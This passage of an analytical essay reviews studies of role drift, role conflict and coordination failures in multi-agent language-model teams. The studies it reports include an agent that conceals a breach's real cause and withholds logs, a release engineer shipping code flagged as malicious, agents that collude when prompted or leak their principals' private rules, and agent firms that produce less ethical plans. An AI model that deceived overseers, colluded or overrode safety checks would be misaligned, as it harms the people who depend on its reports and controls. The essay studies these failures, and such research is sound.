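An automated judge decided which turns were in role. The role field raised the share of turns in role by about six percentage points in both sets of tasks, and the fixed workflow raised it by about ten. With role prompts only, agents that shared a model were in role for 68.7% of turns on the software tasks, compared with 65.8% for a team of ten that mixed model families. Sharing a model therefore doesn't seem to make agents more likely to confuse their roles.

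### Does distance measure disobedience?

A message can resemble another role's work without exceeding the agent's authority. A reviewer that quotes a corrected line of code to explain a fault sounds like a programmer but has not changed the code. "I recommend approving the release" and "I approve the release" are nearly the same text, but only the second exceeds the agent's authority if approval belongs to the technology officer. ATC's speech-act and contract terms are meant to catch such differences, but they contribute less to the score than distance does.

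In a pilot study, Maliha and colleagues labelled turns as stable or drifted by a fixed set of criteria. The drifted turns had an average score of 1.47, of which the two distance terms made up 1.06. They averaged 0.31 contract breaches each. Since a turn can't contain a fraction of a breach, at least 69% of the drifted turns broke no rule that the system could detect. The contracts may have left out important rules, or many of these turns may only have sounded like another role.

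In the pilot, D_out and D_leak also rose together, with a correlation of 0.76. Maliha and colleagues conclude that agents drift towards other roles and not just away from their own. But part of the correlation may be built into the measure. In the two-role example, the two terms are always equal because whatever lies outside one role lies inside the other.

The score doesn't agree well with the judge either. In the one-model team with role prompts only, the average score on enterprise tasks was 0.34, slightly below the pilot's average of 0.36 for *stable* turns, yet the judge rated 27.4% of the team's turns on these tasks as out of role. Maliha and colleagues caution against using the pilot averages as limits for the later tests, but a good measure of role drift should be higher when more than a quarter of turns have drifted. The judge's figures also need care, because it rated a single agent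 that did all the software work as in role on only 63.2% of turns, although that agent had no colleagues whose jobs it could take over.

ATC's low scores are weak evidence that it works, because it rewrites messages to lower those scores. The gain in completed tasks is better evidence that ATC is useful, but that gain may not come from keeping agents in role. A team of twelve agents on several models completed 73.9% of enterprise tasks when ATC rewrote only messages that scored above 0.35, and 76.4% when it rewrote every message, including those that scored no worse than a typical stable turn. Rewriting a message seems to help even when it was already in role, much as GPT-5.5 improved its programs by reviewing them.

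The evaluation of ATC lacks a comparison with a team in which a model rewrites every message without any vectors, guided only by a plain instruction to keep to the agent's role. If that worked as well as ATC, the geometry would be unnecessary. Without rewriting, ATC completed 69.7% of the enterprise tasks, compared with 59.2% for role prompts alone. As with RoleFix's detector, it is unclear how a system that leaves the messages unchanged could help this much.

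Even if ATC works as intended, the contract and examples that define the role remain outside the agent. A Verifier may start planning in every draft, but the other agents will see only the corrected versions. The team then behaves as if the Verifier stayed in its role, even though the Verifier is no more likely than before to do so without correction.

Training could change that inclination. Cemri and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for actions that suit their roles, and Shekkizhar and colleagues expect that eliminating echoing completely will require training on conversations between agents, but neither group tested this. In a company built on one model, the programmer and the reviewer share the same weights, so rewarding the reviewer for finding faults would also change the programmer. The training would therefore have to teach the model to keep whatever role it is given.

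## Whether role differences last

*Experiential Co-Learning of Software-Developing Agents* (Qian, Dang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatDev takes 148 seconds on average to produce a program. ChatDev also drops the dialogue at the end of each phase, which leaves a reviewer perhaps a minute to develop a distinct outlook. All the roles work towards the same program, so an agent rarely has to choose between its function and the project. Even if copies of one model can develop lasting functional differences, a system like this could hardly have shown them.

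Role violations are still worth sorting by the behaviour the agent moves towards, because that behaviour is a clue to the cause.

### Which way agents stray

An agent can drift from its role and start acting like its conversation partner, another role in the team, or the model's default general assistant. It can also put its own function ahead of the project, as when a reviewer blocks finished software. Only this last type would count as departmental interest. The table sorts the main cases from earlier sections by these types.

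| Direction | Cases | How clear they are |
|---|---|---|
| The partner | CAMEL assistants that start giving instructions; chatbots that adopt a style only their partner's prompt required; hotel customers that confirm bookings | Clear for the assistants and chatbots, ambiguous for the customers |
| Another role | ChatDev's product officer, which ended a discussion; HyperAgent's Navigator, which worked out a fix | Both ambiguous |
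| The general assistant | A Planner that answers the question itself | Ambiguous |
| The agent's own function | Consultants that stop emailing colleagues who object; reviewers that find fault with correct code | Both have simpler explanations |

When an agent playing a hotel customer offers help, it may be copying its partner or reverting to its assistant training. A CAMEL assistant that gives orders, however, is departing from that training.

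In the team that Yang and colleagues studied, the Planner, despite its prompt, stated a final answer in up to 18% of first rounds, depending on the model. A chat model normally answers the question it gets, so the Planner may have reverted to that default. But answering was also the Executor's job, so the Planner may instead have taken on the Executor's role. The product officer and the Navigator are ambiguous cases because neither clearly broke a written rule.

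The consultants look most like a department uniting to defend itself, but their narrow tasks could explain their behavior. Similarly, the reviewers may have objected because they were prompted to find faults.

Counts of role disobedience can't show how rarely reviewers keep objecting to a finished program, because MAST would probably record that behavior under another category. Such a reviewer is still reviewing, so a judge would have little reason to mark it as disobeying its role and might mark repeated steps instead. The judge marked repeated steps in nearly all of ChatDev's runs with Qwen, and those runs would include any overzealous reviewers along with agents that repeated themselves for no particular reason. Someone would have to read the traces to check whether reviewers caused most of the repetition and whether they went on after the code worked.

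### A role against the model's own judgement

An agent may also leave its role because the role calls for a conclusion that the model would not otherwise reach. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, tested this with TRUST, a system that rates political statements. Its critical advocate looks for a statement's weaknesses, its charitable advocate looks for the statement's legitimate core, and its balanced advocate takes no side. Each reads a fact-check report before writing. In the original system, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the critical advocate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 the charitable one and GPT-5.2 the balanced one.

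Mistral Large then read the advocates' reasoning and classified each text's stance. Dietrich gives a critical stance the value −1, a balanced one 0 and a charitable one +1, and averages the difference between the stance an advocate took and the stance its role required:

DDI = (1/N) Σ (r_taken − r_required).

The sign of this *directional drift index* shows the direction in which agents departed from their roles, which MAST's counts do not show. A charitable advocate that always turned critical would score −2. Claude scored −1.36 over 150 texts and stayed charitable in only 15.

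The prompt partly explains this. It gave fact-check results priority over the role, so Claude may often have been following that instruction when it dropped the role. Dietrich then added an instruction to look for the valid core of a statement even when the fact check contradicted it, and put this instruction ahead of the priority rule. With the new prompt and English statements, Claude stayed charitable in 39% of runs, while Mistral Large stayed charitable in 67% in the same role. Dietrich's figures imply that when Claude left the role, it turned critical about 62% of the time and neutral otherwise, while Mistral turned critical only about 31% of the time. Mistral was classifying its own texts here, which may have raised its score.

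The advocates also rated each statement's factual quality from −2 to +2. The table shows how many runs stayed in role at each rating, for Claude with the new prompt and for Gemini in a separate test of the critical role.

| Advocate's rating of the facts | Claude stayed charitable | Gemini stayed critical |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | No runs | 22 of 22 |
| −1 | 0 of 75 | 56 of 72 |
| 0 | 18 of 35 | 0 of 2 |
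| +1 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 32 |
| +2 | No runs | 0 of 22 |

Claude never stayed charitable towards a statement it rated as distorted, and Gemini never stayed critical of one it rated as sound. In two of five runs, Gemini, as the critic, defended the statement that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, a view with support in mainstream economics.

The same agent wrote the argument and gave the rating, which makes the pattern less striking. An advocate that has turned against a statement will naturally rate its facts low, so the table may partly record one judgement twice. Ratings from an independent judge would be a better test.

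Dietrich concludes that a model's assessment of the facts overrides its role, and that better prompts can only change how often this happens for each kind of statement. This seems premature because both versions of Claude's prompt contained the rule that facts come before the role. A prompt without that rule might produce a more stubborn advocate.

The critical advocate is more relevant to a software firm because its job resembles a reviewer's. It stopped criticising once it found little wrong, whereas an agent devoted to criticism would have carried on. If Gemini's prompt contained the same priority rule, however, it may only have been following instructions. The three advocates ran on different models, so the study can't show whether copies of one model would fall back on the same judgement. They probably would, because their weights are identical.

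### Experience that outlasts a project

A role persists only if something carries it from one project to the next. Qian, Dang and colleagues added one such mechanism to ChatDev in a system called Co-Learning, where the instructor and the assistant each have a memory of earlier projects.

During training, the two agents write programs for practice requests, and the system saves every version of the code. It scores each version s by

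ω(s) = similarity to the request × similarity to the final version × c,

where c is 1 if the code compiles and 0 if it doesn't. It then looks for *shortcuts*, which are pairs of versions at least two steps apart where the later one scores much better. For each shortcut, the system writes an instruction that would lead directly from the earlier version to the later one. Suppose that one version of a board game has no check for a winner, and that a version three steps later has a working check. The instruction would be to add the whole check at once.

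The instructor's memory stores the earlier code with the instruction, and the assistant's memory stores the instruction with the later code. On a new project, each agent looks up the entries closest to its current situation and uses them as examples. Qian, Dang and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 with the quality score ChatDev's developers had used.

| Who had a memory | Quality |
|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.4267 |
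| The instructor only | 0.5305 |
| The assistant only | 0.6840 |
| Both agents | 0.7304 |

So differences between roles can outlast a project if the harness stores them, but these are differences in know-how. The instructor's and assistant's memories are halves of the same 537 shortcuts, and the formula that selected them rewards working code that matches the request. It has no term for a goal that the instructor might have and the assistant might not. The memories also belong to positions in the dialogue, so a reviewer and a tester that both instruct the programmer would seem to share one.

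The experiment measured the quality of the software and did not test whether the roles persisted. One test would be to give the instructor's memory to an agent with no role prompt and see whether it starts instructing other agents. If it did, the role would have outlasted its prompt, but it would still differ from a person's career because the operator could copy the memory to many other agents or delete it.

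### Ten players, one model

Differences can also emerge while a group works on a single task. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a game in which each agent guesses a whole number and the ten guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses, don't know how many players there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

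Identical players do badly at this game. Suppose the target is 400 and all ten players guess 50. The total is 500, so they all learn that it was too high and drop to 30. The total is now 300, so they all go up again. A group does better if some players react strongly and others hardly move. Riedl cites earlier research in which human groups solved the game by settling into specialised roles of this kind.

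Riedl ran 200 groups on GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. In one, the agents received only the rules. In another, each also had a persona, with a name, an occupation, a personality and a set of values. In the last, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. To look for stable differences, Riedl compared every guess with an equal share of the target,

d = guess − target / 10,

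and tested whether a statistical model of d fitted the data better when each agent had its own typical level or its own rate of change.

More groups showed such differences with personas than without, and still more with the extra instruction. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which discusses the experiment, gives the example of agents that consistently guess lower numbers than others. Some agents also drew on their personas in their written reasoning. One justified starting near the middle by citing its experience of corralling cattle.

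These differences lasted for many rounds, but the persona was in the prompt the whole time. The main experiment therefore shows a steady effect of the prompt but can't show whether any of it would remain without the persona. Removing the personas halfway through a game, while keeping the record of earlier rounds, would test this directly. Riedl attributes the differences in the groups without personas to random variation and temporary drift, so ten copies with the same instructions did not become stable specialists just by playing together, at least within one game.

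The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. In a further analysis, groups did better when their agents both complemented one another and were aligned on the target, but neither property alone predicted success.

### When a role and the shared goal conflict

The priority test requires a case in which an agent harms the group by performing its function. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical one. A retailer has one agent that tries to keep products in stock and another that tries to avoid having cash tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months' supply, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks everything as critical. The cash agent responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets,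 but the company loses its bulk discounts and its profit.

This behavior is what departmental interest would look like, but it doesn't require any disposition in the model, because each agent has its own target in its instructions. ChatDev's programmer and reviewer have no such targets.

The closest actual experiment compared one model working alone with the same model working as a firm. Shen and colleagues set twelve tasks in which profit conflicted with ethical conduct. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. One of these asked for a plan to raise a bank's profits, and was based on a case in which a lender had sought higher profits through discriminatory loans. The other two were software tasks, including the news recommender described in the first section.

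With Claude Opus 4.1, the consulting firms scored about 0.55 higher than the single agent on business and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. Part of the ethics gap arose because the single agent sometimes refused the job. Excluding those refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. People who rated a sample of 74 proposals also found the firms' proposals less ethical.

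Job titles don't seem to explain why the multi-agent firm behaved worse than the single agent. In the consulting tasks, Shen and colleagues gave the single agent the list of roles too and asked it to simulate a discussion among the consultants before writing its report, and it still behaved better. Something about dividing the work among separate agents must have mattered, such as the narrow tasks or what each agent could see.

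The result also offers some evidence against departmental interest. A department that puts itself first should harm the firm's goal, but these firms pursued their stated goal more successfully. They did so without an ethical limit that the model respected when it worked alone. This is a loss for an owner who cares about that limit, but no agent gained at the firm's expense.

With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a hospital task, where the agents had to decide which patients to treat for sepsis. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, because the single agent and the firm improved by the same amount. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap in the GPT models they tested. Since the gap nearly vanished in two of the three settings, it looks more like a weakness in how some models handle a partial view of a problem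 than a conflict of interests that dividing a model into roles inevitably creates.

Shen and colleagues also created mixed incentives by telling some agents to ignore ethics and giving others ordinary prompts. The firms with the best trade-offs between business and ethics often had only one kind of agent. This suggests that conflicting aims can hurt a firm whose agents all have the same weights, but the researchers had written those aims into the prompts.

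### Separate principals

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026) examines conflicting aims more closely. Each agent works for its own *principal*, a person or organisation whose instructions and interests the other agents can't see. In some scenarios the principals want the same thing, and in others their interests partly or completely conflict. The study includes more than 2,500 recorded runs on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

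In one scenario, two agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an incident commander and a forensics investigator, had to explain a security breach. Following private instructions, the commander covered up the real cause and withheld the log entry that would have settled the matter. In its report, the commander blamed a fault in a content delivery service, while the investigator blamed the misuse of an access token. Anyone who read only the two reports might have concluded that operations and security had become rival departments.

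A release scenario is even closer to the simulated software firm. A security agent marked a package as malicious and wrote "BLOCK", but the release engineer shipped the code anyway. The study classes this among the cases in which a private instruction prevails over the evidence. That instruction could explain the decision without the engineer's title, although an engineer that puts shipping above everything else would also do this.

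Agents in the cooperative scenarios also had job titles, such as financial analyst, technical specialist and communications analyst on legal teams. They failed mostly by neglecting each other. In one antitrust case, the lead agent wrote that it had not received an expert's report, but the technical specialist had the report and the lead had never asked for it. Another lead finished alone after deciding that its colleagues had "no role in this deliverable". Neither lead gained anything by this, and both could have gotten the missing help by sending a message.

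Agents with titles and compatible interests mostly overlooked one another, while agents deliberately concealed information where their private instructions called for it. This supports the idea that separate principals, rather than job titles, produce conflict. The comparison is loose because the scenarios differ in many other ways and all have separate principals. The study also aims only to identify which failures occur, not to estimate how often. A cleaner experiment would run the security breach scenario twice with the same titles and model, leaving out the cover-up instructions the second time.

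Even agents with a principal of their own often failed to defend that principal's interests. Buyers' agents told sellers about their principals' private spending rules. In another scenario, a shopper needed eight tents, and the merchant's agent would offer only two although it had 40 in stock. The shopper's agent pointed out that a public shipping board contradicted the merchant, but then gave up the purchase. Both agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If explicit instructions to defend someone's interests work this unreliably, a job title alone seems unlikely to produce that loyalty.

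The study is also relevant to the worry that copies of a model assigned to check one another might secretly cooperate against the people who assigned them. When prompts suggested collusion, some models' buyer agents colluded in almost every market, while others refused. None colluded without such a prompt.

### Three positions

People can accept all of this and still disagree about whether a firm of copies has anything like departments. Three positions seem defensible.

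#### Roles are shallow and reversible

The case for this position starts with how easily a role can be removed. Yang and colleagues deleted the role clauses from their agents' prompts and kept the same agents, order of work and budget. On each of three models, the share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer rose from at most 12% to at least 84.6%. Most of the change came from the Planner, which seldom answered with its role clauses but nearly always did without them. In the best-documented violations, agents clearly shift towards their partner, which also fits this view.

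Yang and colleagues' numbers overstate the effect somewhat, because the prompt without roles also asked each agent for its current best answer. They also compared separate runs rather than removing the role from an experienced Planner. Within those limits, this position describes ChatDev and similar systems well. It is weaker as a forecast because it is based on agents that had little history to retain.

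#### The failures already resemble those of organisations

A defender of this position could reply that human departments rarely fail because people are disloyal, and more often fail because people assume that somebody else is handling the rest of the problem. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and Shen and colleagues think that something similar happened in their firms. A discriminatory lending plan is still a problem for the bank that receives it, even if none of the agents wanted one. If the firm's behavior is what matters, then requiring a preference that outlasts the role prompt is too strict.

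The cause matters as well as the result to someone who has to repair the firm. An agent with too narrow a view needs more information, but an agent with an interest of its own might use that information to get its way. The improvement with Opus 4.5 favours the narrow-view explanation, although the news task shows that a better model doesn't always close the gap. Simple review steps didn't close it either when Shen and colleagues tried them. Present evidence shows that the outcomes resemble those of human firms, but it hasn't established that the motives do.

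#### Divergence needs memory or training

The third position is that today's roles are shallow because of how the systems are designed. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a theoretical paper on large groups of small language models, proposes that agents with identical weights could develop a stable division of labour through diverging memories alone, once task pressure and group size pass a critical point. A slight early difference would lead an agent to certain jobs, and its memory of them would make it better suited to similar jobs.

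*Cognitive Cells* presents this as a hypothesis to test. It suggests measuring the entropy of the distribution of roles, which measures how evenly a group's work is spread over jobs. The measurement would have to follow each agent over time, because a team-wide figure would be the same for four agents that rotate through four jobs as for four agents that each keep one.

Riedl's game provides weak evidence that role differences can last. Riedl suggests that when agents thought about one another, slight differences between their personas grew into self-reinforcing roles because the agents adjusted to the game's shared history. The initial differences came from the personas, so it is unclear whether memory could also produce them.

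Some designers already propose the conditions that this position requires. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes research groups made of agents, in which the lead investigators persist and have stable identities and memories of their own work. The paper warns of too much similarity rather than too much divergence. It argues that language-model agents start out alike, even when they come from different model families, and that organisations tend to drift towards what they already know, so designers have to build in diversity and maintain it. Separate training, as with the searcher and generator that had their own add-on weights, could make role differences last longer than memory would, because deleting an agent's notes would leave the training in place.

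But neither route necessarily leads an agent to put its department's interests ahead of the firm's. Memory could make roles different and lasting without changing an agent's priorities. For example, a programmer with years of notes on programming could be a very good specialist and still hand over the code whenever the firm needs it.

An experiment could test whether role differences last without taking years. A team would let a reviewer agent and a programmer agent keep private notes over several hundred projects, then replace both role prompts with the same neutral one and show each agent a finished, correct program. If the former reviewer held up the release and the former programmer did not, the team could erase the reviewer's notes and repeat the test. If the reviewer then approved the program, its earlier role behavior would have depended on the notes. Someone would still have to read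 the notes to learn what kind of role behavior they had preserved, because an instruction such as "never approve on the first pass" is a role prompt stored in another file.
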